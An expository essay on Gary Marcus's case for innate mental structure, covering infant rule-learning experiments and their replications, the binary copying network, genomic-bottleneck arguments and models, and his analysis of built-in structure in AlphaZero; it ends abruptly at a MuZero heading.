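# Gary Marcus on innate structure in minds and machines

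## Nativism, empiricism and Marcus's experiments on abstract rules

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist who has studied how children acquire language and what neural networks can and cannot learn. He was a professor at New York University for many years. He thinks learning depends on innate mental structure, and he has argued since the 2010s that artificial intelligence needs more built-in structure than most of its developers want to give it. Both claims are part of an old dispute about where the mind's structure comes from.

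Nativism is the view that a significant part of the mind's machinery is innate. Empiricism is the view that general learning mechanisms, working on experience, supply nearly all of the mind's structure. Plato was an early nativist, and the linguist Noam Chomsky is the best-known modern one. John Locke, who compared the mind at birth to white paper, is the classic empiricist. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, cites a count of more than two dozen meanings of "innate" and uses the word to mean acquired independently of learning. A trait can be innate in this sense and still appear years after birth, as adult teeth do.

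In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, Cain describes a range of views with radical empiricism at one end and massive modularity at the other. Radical empiricists hold that people learn about every subject using the same few domain-general mechanisms. Proponents of massive modularity hold that evolution has equipped the mind with many domain-specific modules, each for one kind of problem and typically containing innate knowledge. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey take a position in between. They hold that infants start with a handful of innate systems, including ones for objects, agents and number, and go well beyond them by learning.

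### The regress argument

In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, Marcus (2022) argues that innateness and learning work together, and complains that people keep treating them as rivals. For example, an animal that falls sick soon after eating something will avoid that taste for a long time. It learns to do this through an innate mechanism suited to that one kind of learning. A chimpanzee raised among humans does not develop a human mind, which suggests to Marcus that human children are born with learning mechanisms that chimpanzees lack. He does not think innate mechanisms have to be domain-specific, and guesses that they are a rich mixture of specific and general ones. He counts anyone who thinks that "some nontrivial stuff is innate" as a nativist.

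Marcus also offers an argument meant to settle the question without experiments. People do learn some ways of learning, such as spacing out their practice, but they need an existing mechanism to learn them with. If that mechanism was also learned, it required an earlier one. The chain cannot go back forever, so at least one learning mechanism must be innate.

The argument is sound but proves very little. A creature born with only a single rule for strengthening associations would satisfy it, and empiricists accept that much innate structure. Margolis and Laurence point out in *In Defense of Nativism* that something has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks don't, and that both camps take that something to be innate. They say the real disagreement is about how many basic mechanisms there are and how specialised these are. Empiricists posit a few, all domain-general, while nativists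 posit many, a good number of them domain-specific, and there are many possible positions in between. Marcus tells believers in learning that they are already nativists, but applying the label to them doesn't resolve this disagreement. To make progress he needs evidence for a particular innate mechanism. The one he has argued for longest is the ability to perform operations over variables, meaning rules that apply to any item, such as "the third syllable repeats the first".

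### Seven-month-olds and made-up syllables

In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus (1999) and three colleagues tested whether babies can learn such a rule. Each of three experiments used 16 infants with a mean age within a few days of seven months. A loudspeaker played two minutes of synthetic speech made of three-syllable strings. Some infants heard only ABA strings, such as "ga ti ga", and others only ABB strings, such as "ga ti ti". The test strings used syllables that none of the infants had heard in training, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe". While a test string repeated, a light flashed beside the loudspeaker and an observer timed how long the infant looked towards it, up to 15 seconds. Babies tend to look longer at what seems new to them, so infants who had learned the pattern should look longer when a test string broke it.

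Nearly all of them did.

| Experiment | Patterns | Mean looking time, same pattern | Mean looking time, other pattern | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ABA, ABB | 6.3 s | 9.0 s | 15 of 16 |
| 2 | ABA, ABB, with phonetic cues controlled | 5.6 s | 7.35 s | 15 of 16 |
| 3 | AAB, ABB | 6.4 s | 8.5 s | 16 of 16 |

Marcus and his colleagues designed the experiments to rule out simpler explanations. Earlier work had shown that infants track transitional probabilities, or how likely one syllable is to follow another. The infants could not rely on those probabilities here because every test syllable was new. In the first experiment, they might still have learned a sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants, so the second experiment removed that cue. They might also have noticed only that ABB strings contain an immediate repetition, so both patterns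 in the third experiment contained one. Marcus and his colleagues also ran simulations with a simple recurrent network, a neural network that reads a sequence item by item and predicts the next. The network failed to tell the patterns apart in new words because it adjusts its connection weights for each word separately. The researchers concluded that infants have at least two learning tools, one that tracks statistics and one that manipulates variables. They left open whether the second is specific to language.

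The effects were very large for infant research. *ManyBabies 3*, the plan by Visser, Geambasu and colleagues for a later replication, lists effect sizes of 1.13, 0.76 and 1.19, where 1 means a difference of one standard deviation. Later studies found much smaller effects. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams, 2019) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found an average effect of 0.25. Infants did better with meaningful stimuli, including speech, faces and pictures of dogs, than with tones or abstract shapes. Rabagliati and colleagues concluded from the distribution of significant results that publication bias alone could not explain the effect, though it could have inflated the average.

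Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, published the first close replication of the original experiment, using the original recordings with 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The babies looked for almost the same time at strings that kept the pattern (6.52 seconds) and strings that broke it (6.60 seconds). Geambașu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the synthetic English syllables sounded strange to Dutch infants and two minutes was too short to get used to them. The larger project, reported by Visser, Geambașu and colleagues (2025) in *ManyBabies 3*, used new syllables chosen to sound natural to infants from many language backgrounds. It tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories and still found strong statistical evidence for no effect, which makes that explanation harder to believe. Age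 made no difference, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning when analysed separately. *Brief Report*, a follow-up of 86 of these infants, found no rule learning at 11 to 18 months either.

A null result in looking time does not show that infants cannot learn rules. A baby may notice a pattern and not care, and some studies found that infants looked longer at the familiar pattern, which would cancel out longer looking at the new one in an average. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, concede that infant methods have limits that larger samples cannot fix. Still, given the null result from 839 infants, the 1999 experiments no longer give good grounds for saying that a typical seven-month-old extracts an abstract rule from two minutes of syllables.

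### Copying 1111

Marcus has a second argument that does not depend on experiments with babies. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), Marcus (2003) gives four examples in which the output is the same as the input: 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000. When asked for the output for 1111, people say 1111. But the last digit was 0 in every example, so the data fit equally well with a rule that copies the first three digits and writes 0 as the fourth. Marcus trained a small network on inputs of this kind, which are all even numbers in binary, and then gave it 1111. It generally returned 1110.

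The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks. The network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a layer of hidden units between them. After each example, the procedure changes the weight on every connection by an amount proportional to

(activity of the sending unit) × (error signal at the receiving unit).

The last input unit is always 0 during training. Each weight change is multiplied by the activation of the unit the weight leads from, so the weights leading out of that input unit keep their starting values. The error signal at an output unit depends on the difference between that unit's output and its target. The target for the last output unit is always 0, so every correction to the weights feeding it pushes its output towards 0. The other three output units can influence the last one only through the hidden units they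 share, and the network still has to learn the weights from the hidden units to each output separately. What the other three have learned about copying therefore does not carry over to the last one. Marcus calls this "training independence".

More experience with the last digit did not help. In another simulation, the network learned to invert all 16 four-digit inputs, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, when an extra input unit was off. When that unit was on, it learned to copy, but again only numbers ending in 0. It still failed to copy 1111, even though its training had now included many 1s in the last position. A network trained on sentences like "a rose is a rose" likewise did not complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Jeff Elman, who had designed that type of network, replied with a case in which it did generalise. Marcus answered that Elman's case was not a one-to-one function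 and stayed within the range of the training data. He had chosen copying because every new input requires a new output, so memorising earlier examples does not help.

Marcus does not call 1110 a mistake, since the data justify that inference. He also accepts that people sometimes generalise just as narrowly. When experimenters secretly distorted the feedback people got while pointing at one or two targets, the people corrected their aim mostly near those targets. Marcus agrees, too, that neural networks can represent rules. If a single unit stands for the whole number, and a single connection with a weight of 1 links it to the output, the network copies any number, because its design leaves it almost nothing else to learn.

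That last case shows why he thinks a learner must be capable of operations over variables before training. The four examples fit both "copy everything" and "copy three digits and write 0". Something in the learner has to favour the first rule, and a learner that treats each column as a separate problem cannot represent that rule. So a system that generalises as people do must already be able to distinguish a variable from the items that fill it, represent a relation between variables, and apply that relation to an item it has never encountered. It can then learn from training which relation holds.

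### What has to be there first?

Marcus's result has held up for the kind of network he tested. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the exercise with five-digit numbers, training on even numbers and testing on odd ones. A plain single-layer network failed again. A convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights at every position, succeeded and could handle numbers of any length, because what it learns about one column applies to all of them. Converting the digits to a single quantity and fitting a straight line also worked. Both remedies are priors, assumptions that make a system favour some generalisations before it sees data, and here the designers put them in. That supports Marcus, but sharing weights across positions is a modest piece of structure, much less than a general facility for algebra.

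The comparison with people may also be unfair. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) points out that people find the copying task easy because the identity function is obvious to them. They can see that the fourth output digit corresponds to the fourth input digit. Nothing in the plain network marks the two units as counterparts, and if the inputs were pixels and the outputs digit categories, there would be no unique identity function to find. People therefore start the task knowing how the two rows of digits match, which the network isn't given.

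The infant study prompted replies from network modellers. In *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018), Raquel Alhama and Willem Zuidema asked what a network needs to learn fully general identity rules, such as "the third syllable repeats the first". They found that common types of network consistently failed to learn such rules from the data alone. They worked with echo state networks, in which most connections keep their initial random values and training adjusts only the output. These networks needed either "pre-wiring", a representation of context defined in advance, or "pre-training", experience from before the task. Pre-wiring fits Marcus's nativism, but pre-training fits it less well, because something a learner gets from earlier experience is not innate.

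Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, took that second route much further. They gave 25 people 14 examples from an invented language, in which strings of nonsense words stand for rows of coloured circles, and asked them to interpret ten new strings. People had to work out that some words name colours while others act as functions on the words around them. Their answers followed the algebraic rules exactly in 80.7 per cent of cases. Lake and Baroni then trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on many such puzzles, each with its own randomly generated grammar, without adding any symbolic machinery. After training, they froze the weights and gave the network the same puzzle as the people. Its sampled answers followed the rules 82.4 per cent of the time, and it made some of the same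 kinds of error as people. A basic transformer that had not been trained on many puzzles predicted people's answers far less well.

This network acquired the skill it used on the test puzzle by training on other puzzles. The argument from 1111 establishes only that such a skill must be available before a given task, not before any experience. A nativist can reply that the transformer was no blank slate, since its designers had built in shared weights and a mechanism for relating any item in the input to any other. Lake and Baroni also chose the training puzzles, and no child grows up learning from thousands of randomly generated grammars. They say themselves that they model adults' skills, not how people acquire them. These are good reasons to doubt that children acquire the skill as the network did, but they are not evidence that children are born with it.

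Even if the 1999 study had replicated perfectly, it could not have supplied that evidence, because seven-month-olds have already had seven months of experience. Studies of younger infants are more relevant, but their findings are limited. In *Visual abstract rule learning by 3- and 4-month-old infants*, Ferguson and Waxman report success with pictures in a sample of 40. Marcus cites work on newborns, but according to the ManyBabies 3 plan, newborns in a 2008 study distinguished ABB strings from ABC strings but not ABA from ABC. They seem to have noticed a syllable that came twice in a row. An inborn detector for immediate repetition would be innate structure, but much less of it than the ability to operate over variables. Marcus looks for firmer evidence in biology and in "prewiring", his term for brain organisation that develops before experience begins.

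## How genes build a brain, according to The Birth of the Mind

In *The Birth of the Mind*, Marcus (2004) made the biological case for innate structure to general readers. The Human Genome Project had recently estimated that humans have no more than 30,000 to 40,000 genes, far fewer than biologists expected. Paul Ehrlich of Stanford University concluded that genes cannot matter very much to the mind, because 30,000 are too few to account for the brain's complexity. According to Simpatico's (2005) review, this "gene shortage" argument is one of two that Marcus tries to answer in the book. The other is based on the brain's plasticity, its capacity to reorganise. A child who loses the left hemisphere may recover the ability to speak, which seems odd if genes have set aside a place for language in advance.

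Marcus had to explain how so few genes could specify a brain, and how a brain with innate structure could be so flexible. According to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024), the estimated number of genes has since fallen to roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes the shortage look worse.

### Genes as conditional instructions

Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, and a liver cell differs from a nerve cell because it uses different ones. One stretch of a gene's DNA specifies a protein, and regulatory proteins can attach to other stretches to turn production up or down. Marcus reads the two together as a conditional instruction: IF certain signals are present in the cell, THEN make this protein. The condition is chemical. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) point out in *The Genomic Code* that a DNA sequence directly encodes only how readily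 molecules bind to one another, and those affinities determine which genes a cell uses.

Some proteins, such as keratin and collagen, are building material. Others, called regulatory proteins, meet the conditions that switch on other genes. Some of those genes make regulatory proteins in turn, so a single gene can start a long cascade. Marcus (2002), in *How can a small number of genes build a complex mental machine?*, gives the example of Pax-6, which controls eye development in animals from fruit flies to mice. Flies that lack it have no eyes, and people who lack it have no irises. Its protein launches a cascade of about 2,500 genes. When the Swiss biologist Walter Gehring triggered that cascade on a fruit fly's antenna, the fly grew an extra eye there. Pax-6 starts this process without containing a description of an eye, and the other genes in the cascade carry out the rest.

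A gene's activity can also depend on a combination of conditions. If ten regulatory proteins can each be present or absent in a cell, they allow 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. A gene that responds to only one combination will be active in one kind of cell and inactive in the others. The same gene can also have different effects in different tissues. *The Birth of the Mind by Gary Marcus (Book Review)* (2016) illustrates this with an imaginary "Regulator X", which acts one way in developing bone and another in a developing nervous system because the chemicals around it differ.

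This reuse matters to Marcus because he thinks the brain develops like any other organ. "A gene is a gene is a gene," he writes in a passage quoted in Wells's (2004) review of *The Birth of the Mind*. Marcus later noted that more than 90 per cent of human genes are active in brain development. If genes can build an intricate heart without learning, they can presumably build intricate brain tissue too. But a heart doesn't have to contain a grammar or a concept of number, so the comparison supports innate anatomy better than it supports innate ideas.

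Marcus borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's comparison of the genome to a cake recipe. No gene corresponds to a particular neuron, just as no crumb of the cake corresponds to the first word of the recipe. Marcus adds that there is no master chef, since cells and genes coordinate by sending each other signals.

### Prewiring and rewiring

Marcus also uses conditional genes to explain the puzzle about plasticity. The book describes experiments in which researchers moved cells from one part of a developing animal to another. Some of the cells that were moved early developed well in their new position, but cells past a certain stage of maturity did not. A cell can adjust to its surroundings only if its genes respond to local signals, so an embryo's flexibility doesn't show that genes play only a small role in its development.

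The philosopher Mirko Farina explains Marcus's terms in *Three Approaches to Human Cognitive Development*. A hardwired ability is fixed by the genome and develops rigidly. Marcus rejects hardwiring as an account of the mind. What is prewired can still change with experience, which he calls rewiring.

His main example comes from the visual cortex. In many mammals, including humans, cells that respond mainly to the left eye and cells that respond mainly to the right form alternating stripes called ocular dominance columns. Many species of monkey develop these stripes in the womb, before they have any visual experience. Their nerve cells fire spontaneously, and this activity helps sort the connections from the two eyes. Experience can then alter the pattern. When researchers keep one eye of a young animal shut, the open eye takes over cortex that the closed eye would have used.

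It is debatable whether firing in the womb counts as experience. Marcus himself calls such activity "internally self-generated experiences", and the brain may process it with the same mechanisms it later uses to learn from light. But spontaneous firing contains no information about the outside world, so the stripes are innate in Marcus's sense, even though they depend on neural activity as well as genes.

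Much of the brain's layout forms without signals across synapses. Cells divide, specialise, migrate and die, and nerve fibres grow towards their targets. Verhage and colleagues (2000) studied mice whose neurons could not release neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries those signals. The newborn mice still had brains with normal basic structure. Marcus cites this as evidence that the brain assembles a "rich first draft" before experience. The evidence is strong for anatomy, but it doesn't show what a newborn mouse knows, because these mice die at birth and their neurons could not have used any knowledge that their wiring contained.

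Much of what Marcus considers prewired is machinery for learning. The ecologist Stephen Emlen raised indigo buntings, which navigate by the stars, in a planetarium. Birds that saw no stars oriented themselves at random, and birds that saw a normal sky oriented themselves normally. A third group, shown a sky that rotated around the star Betelgeuse, behaved as if Betelgeuse marked north. Marcus concludes that a bunting's genes provide the means to build a circuit that finds the point around which the sky turns, rather than a star map.

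Honeybees are a similar case. In a passage from the book quoted in Goodreads' *The Birth of the Mind Quotes*, Marcus proposes that bees have a prewired mathematical function relating the sun's position to their own heading, and that they learn the values for their latitude and the time of year. Bees that had seen only morning light could still navigate by the evening sun. A bee that had only memorised pairs of positions and headings could not have done this, just as Marcus's network could not copy 1111.

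### Why the genome cannot be a wiring list

Counting genes is a poor way to measure what a genome can specify, and it is better to count information. There are four DNA letters, so each letter holds two bits. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the total with what a complete list of the brain's connections would need. He assumed 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. To pick out one target among 100 billion neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or between 36 and 37 bits. That gives:

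genome: 3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits

wiring list: 10¹⁴ synapses × about 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list would need about 600,000 times more space than the whole genome offers, even if all the DNA were used for it. *Lost in translation* considers a much cruder description, estimated at just one bit per synapse, but even that would need about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

Human genes have to supply rules that generate the brain's wiring, but the genes of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, could in principle list every connection. A table of all possible connections between those neurons takes about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*.

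A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size, so a small genome can build an enormous network. This defeats the gene-shortage argument, which depends on the number of genes limiting the complexity of what they can build. Genome size is an odd measure of complexity anyway, since the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human.

The arithmetic also limits what nativists can claim. Six billion bits can distinguish at most 2 to the power of six billion genomes, which is a tiny fraction of the number of ways 100 billion neurons could be connected. Genes can therefore specify only wiring regular enough to compress, such as repeated modules or smooth gradients. Any further detail must come from chance, neural activity or experience.

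None of this shows which mental capacities are innate. Six billion bits could hold the rules for a fairly uniform cortex with a general way of learning, or for specialised circuits for faces, number and grammar. Zador observes that visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring. He suggests that one basic circuit, with minor variations, may serve many different tasks, a view an empiricist would welcome.

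Settling whether a given capacity is innate requires evidence about behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first encounter them. Such direct evidence is much harder to get for people, and the infant rule study fell far short of it.

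### How far Marcus differs from his critics

The philosophers Matteo Mameli and David Papineau objected in 2006 that Marcus had conceded so much to his opponents that his nativism differed little from a moderate anti-nativism. Farina develops the same criticism by comparing Marcus with the neuroconstructivists, who hold that the brain builds itself step by step and that genes and environment matter equally in the process. Farina lists eight points of agreement between the two sides, including inborn predispositions, rewiring and the importance of genes. He concludes that the main difference is "essentially quantitative", a matter of how often learning plays the key role, and that Marcus's view would fit within neuroconstructivism.

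Yet some of the disagreements Farina lists look substantial. On his reading, Marcus thinks that quite a few cognitive structures come from domain-specific learning and survive almost intact into adulthood, whereas neuroconstructivists think that learning is essentially domain-general and that nearly all prewired modules get rewired. If the dispute is about the number and specialisation of innate mechanisms, as Margolis and Laurence hold, then a difference in quantity is what separates nativists from anti-nativists, and Marcus can accept Farina's description and still call himself a nativist.

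Marcus has also complained about critics who broaden "empiricism" to include every possible process and narrow "nativism" until nobody believes it. The complaint is fair, but his own definition of a nativist is so broad that it includes the neuroconstructivists.

To show how late the brain keeps changing, Farina also cites brain-imaging work by Jay Giedd and colleagues, who found a second wave of synapse production around puberty, followed by pruning. Marcus can accept this too, since he never said that prewired structure was permanent. Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, likewise argue that plasticity does not undermine nativism about concepts. How much a brain changes at 14 is weak evidence of how much organisation it had at birth. But if experience replaced nearly all of that organisation, prewiring would explain much less about the adult mind, and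 neither side has a good estimate of how much survives.

Marcus expects evolution to favor a lot of prewiring because learning takes time and resources. Farina suspects that Marcus may be using this argument in place of an account of how development works. Zador makes the evolutionary argument more carefully. He imagines one species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth and another that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally capable, the first will outcompete the second. If learning leads to a higher final level, or the environment changes quickly, the second may do better. Humans have an unusually long childhood and could well be like the second species, so the argument does not settle how much of the human mind is prewired.

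### The genomic bottleneck

Zador uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the gap between the genome and the wiring it has to produce. He thinks it may be useful, because a genome that cannot record every detail of a circuit has to pass on general wiring rules, which are more likely to work in new situations.

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, modelled the idea with two artificial neural networks. The larger one classifies handwritten digits and has 636,010 parameters. The smaller one acts as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a ten-bit label, and given the labels of two neurons, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. Doing this for every pair generates the whole large network. The researchers trained the large network briefly on digits, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, generated a new large network from it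 and repeated the cycle 500 times. They then tested what a newly generated network could do without any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before any training | Accuracy of a fully trained, uncompressed network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

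A network with random connections gets about 10 per cent on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections among the neurons in the digit network, its accuracy fell to that level, so its earlier accuracy depended on how the connections were arranged.

This goes beyond the grid example by showing that compact rules can specify a particular skill, not just a repeating pattern. The results gave less support to the idea that the bottleneck favours general rules. In the photograph task, the generated networks had a head start but did not learn faster afterwards. A network generated for digits learned to classify clothing somewhat more slowly than one with random connections. Transfer from photographs to house numbers worked much better, matching the usual method of copying the whole trained network while using 92 times fewer parameters.

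Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in the experiment as a model of biology. What each large network learns feeds directly into the next version of its genome, whereas animals do not write what they learn into their DNA. The compression in the experiment is also far short of the 600,000-fold gap in humans.

The geneticist Mitchell and the computer scientist Cheney propose a broader theory in *The Genomic Code* (*Trends in Genetics*, 2025). They compare the genome to the compressed middle layer of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes examples, such as pictures of horses, into a small set of variables and can expand those variables into new pictures of horses. In their comparison, evolution does the compressing and development does the expanding. Unlike the autoencoder, an embryo has to build its own decoder again and again as it grows.

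Mitchell and Cheney also reject the idea of the genome as a blueprint, but their account suggests that Marcus's conditional instructions are too simple. They object to describing the genome as a program because that suggests separate instructions for separate steps of development. In their view, many DNA sequences collectively push development towards certain outcomes, and most of them don't correspond to a particular step. This is compatible with the IF–THEN description of a single gene, but it means that a list of such instructions would not reveal a brain's design. Their theory is still mainly an analogy, and they leave open how much of development results from the physics of cells alone.

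They also stress chance, since genetically identical animals raised in effectively identical conditions still turn out differently. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) makes the same point about brains, whose wiring depends partly on random variation that nobody could predict from the genome. A feature of a brain can therefore be innate without being specified by genes.

Other researchers have looked for compressed descriptions of real wiring. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) does this with a detailed map of mouse visual cortex, and *Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables* (2025) with the brain of a fruit fly, which has more than 100,000 neurons. Both represent the wiring with a small number of variables and generate new circuits from them. This fits the idea that the genome stores rules, but it is weak evidence because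 the maps show finished brains, and experience and neural activity can also produce regular wiring.

Two papers from 2026 extend the artificial models. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, a small network generated the connections of a recurrent network, one whose activity feeds back into itself. The recurrent network performed as well as a directly trained one on two tasks, and its connections were far more compressible. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* addresses an animal's need to function while its brain is still growing, which Shuvaev and colleagues left out. Its generator takes the neurons' positions and the animal's stage of development and produces the wiring for that stage. The researchers selected generators by how well the network performed throughout development, whereas earlier work had usually tested only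 the finished network.

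## Marcus's case for built-in structure in AI, and the AlphaZero test

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus asks whether a machine would need a lot of innate structure to reach human-level intelligence, as he thinks people do. In a machine, innate structure is whatever the designers supply before training. He puts the question as a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate representational formats, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. An algorithm is a procedure, such as searching through possible moves in a game. A representational format is a way of laying out information, such as a grid or a tree. Knowledge is content, such as how a knight moves. A true blank slate would have no k or r and almost no a, perhaps just one operation that adjusts connection weights in response to rewards, so it would have to learn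 everything else from experience.

Nobody can calculate anything with this formula, because Marcus doesn't specify f and the terms have no units and overlap. For example, he puts the rules of Go under r, though they could just as well count as k. The formula is more useful as a checklist. The designers of any neural network decide how many layers it has, what its inputs stand for and how it learns, and Marcus complains that they rarely discuss these choices as claims about innateness.

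### Why every learner needs assumptions

Marcus argues that a can never be exactly zero, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. His copying puzzle illustrates the idea. For the last digit of the output alone, a rule can assign 0 or 1 to each of the 16 possible four-digit binary inputs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. The four examples settle the answer for four inputs, which leaves 2¹² = 4,096 rules that fit the data perfectly. Half of these give 1 for the input 1111 and half give 0, so a learner that considers them all equally likely can only guess.

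To do better, it needs a prior. Wolpert's theorem generalises this by showing that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm does equally well on cases it has not seen. So one algorithm can beat another on some problems only by doing worse on others. Marcus cites a similar result for r by Stuart Geman and colleagues.

This supports the minimal claim that every learner needs some built-in assumptions. Like the regress argument, that claim is correct but doesn't trouble most empiricists. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, the philosopher Buckner argues that deep learning vindicates a moderate empiricism with more resources than the version critics usually discuss.

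The strong claim is that human-level AI needs rich structure supplied by its designers. The theorem does not support this. It gives equal weight to all possible problems, and in most of them the answers follow no pattern. The problems people care about do have patterns, so a few weak assumptions, such as a preference for simple rules, might be enough for nearly all of them. To defend the strong claim, Marcus has to use evidence from working systems, and he chooses the ones that seem to count most against it.

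### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used no human games, yet it beat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had learned from them. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind called the first paper "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" and described the program as "starting tabula rasa". (Marcus refers to these programs collectively as "AlphaStar", a name DeepMind later gave to a program that plays the video game StarCraft.)

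David Wu, who created the open-source Go program KataGo, explains the method in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are plausible and who is likely to win. A search procedure tries the suggested moves and the replies to them, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. This usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays itself this way many times, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger.

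The network learned its judgement from self-play, but the designers supplied a good deal else:

- **Tree search.** DeepMind's programmers wrote the procedure for exploring moves and countermoves. Marcus counts it under both a and r.
- **Convolution.** The network shared its weights across the whole board, like the convolutional network that solved the copying task.
- **Rules and board.** The program did not have to discover the grid or the legal moves, which Marcus places under r.
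- **Symmetry.** A Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board, and AlphaGo Zero had a special sampling method that exploited this. Marcus calls it a mixture of a and k. DeepMind left it out of the chess experiments, since chess lacks that symmetry.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives more detail. The input was a stack of 17 grids of 19 by 19 points. The network had one convolutional block followed by 19 or 39 residual blocks, which are pairs of convolutional layers with a shortcut around them. Its human designers also chose to use a single network for both moves and winning chances, which added 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent.

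So Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate. But DeepMind did say that the program had the basic rules, and nothing in Marcus's list undermines DeepMind's main finding that a program could reach superhuman strength without human games or advice on strategy.

DeepMind's 2015 system for Atari video games came closer to a blank slate. It received the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions. It had convolution built in, but no rules, game-specific representations, symmetry tricks or tree search. Marcus assumes that it could not have learned to play Go at the top level, and infers that AlphaGo's strength comes partly from its extra innate structure. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari approach on Go, failed and did not report it, but he has no evidence. His inference is plausible, but the two systems differ in too many ways to tell how much any one part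 contributed.

Marcus also presents tree search as new evidence for nativism about language, because he and Chomsky think that children need innate machinery for representing trees. This evidence is poor, because a tree of possible moves has little to do with the grammatical structure of a sentence. Marcus himself also thinks that people probably learn to search through moves, an ability that DeepMind built in.

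Marcus is more convincing about how far the results generalise. Go, chess and shogi are games for two players with no chance and no hidden information. The poker program DeepStack needed different built-in structure, and a game like Diplomacy also requires players to form coalitions. Marcus expected that even a single system for both board games and Atari games would probably need more innate machinery than the separate systems for each had.

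### Ten candidates for innate structure

Marcus lists ten things that designers might build into AI systems. He first presented the list in a 2017 debate with the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. It combines ideas from *The Algebraic Mind* with Spelke's research on infants.

Three items concern symbols: structured, algebraic representations, which build complex descriptions from parts; operations over variables; and the distinction between types and tokens, such as cups in general and the cup on this table.

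Five concern the physical world. A system should be able to represent objects. It should also be able to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and individuals that persist over time. It should know about affordances, meaning what an object allows someone to do with it, and about spatiotemporal contiguity, meaning things move along connected paths without jumping. It also needs translational invariance, the ability to recognise something wherever it appears, which convolution provides.

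The last two items are causality and a capacity for cost-benefit analysis. Marcus later thought he should have included time, and perhaps the ability to infer other people's intentions.

Most of these belong under r, and many are useful for almost any task, unlike the rules of Go. But Marcus has no clear test for what should be on the list. Steven Pinker's list of candidates for humans is much longer and includes fear, food, kinship and mating. Spelke, who proposes about six core systems, told Marcus she doubts there are many more, because an infant with too many would struggle to know which one to use.

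Marcus considers it indisputable that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it said. He admits that his other argument, that adding the right knowledge made the programs better, is weaker. He thinks it is sound for games but does not know how far it generalises, since he knows of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many problems.

One objection is that evolution is a form of learning, so innate structure is learned too. Marcus replies that this stretches "learning" to cover everything Locke and Plato disagreed about, and that one could then call rock formations a product of learning. In his view, evolution builds machinery that contains prior knowledge, and each animal still starts life with that machinery.

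This answers the objection for animals, but a stronger version applies to AI. An automated process could discover useful structure over many generations of systems, much as the genomic-bottleneck experiments produced compact rules for wiring a skilled network. Each new system would still start with plenty of structure, as Marcus says, but its designers would not have had to think of it, which would count against the strong claim.

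Marcus describes DeepMind's approach as "reductive," meaning that it gets a system working and then removes as much innate structure as possible. He objects that less is not always better, since a baby ibex on a cliff cannot safely learn by falling. He would rather start with what psychologists know about people. Researchers have still kept removing built-in parts since 2018, and their results show which ones mattered.

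### MuZero and the rules

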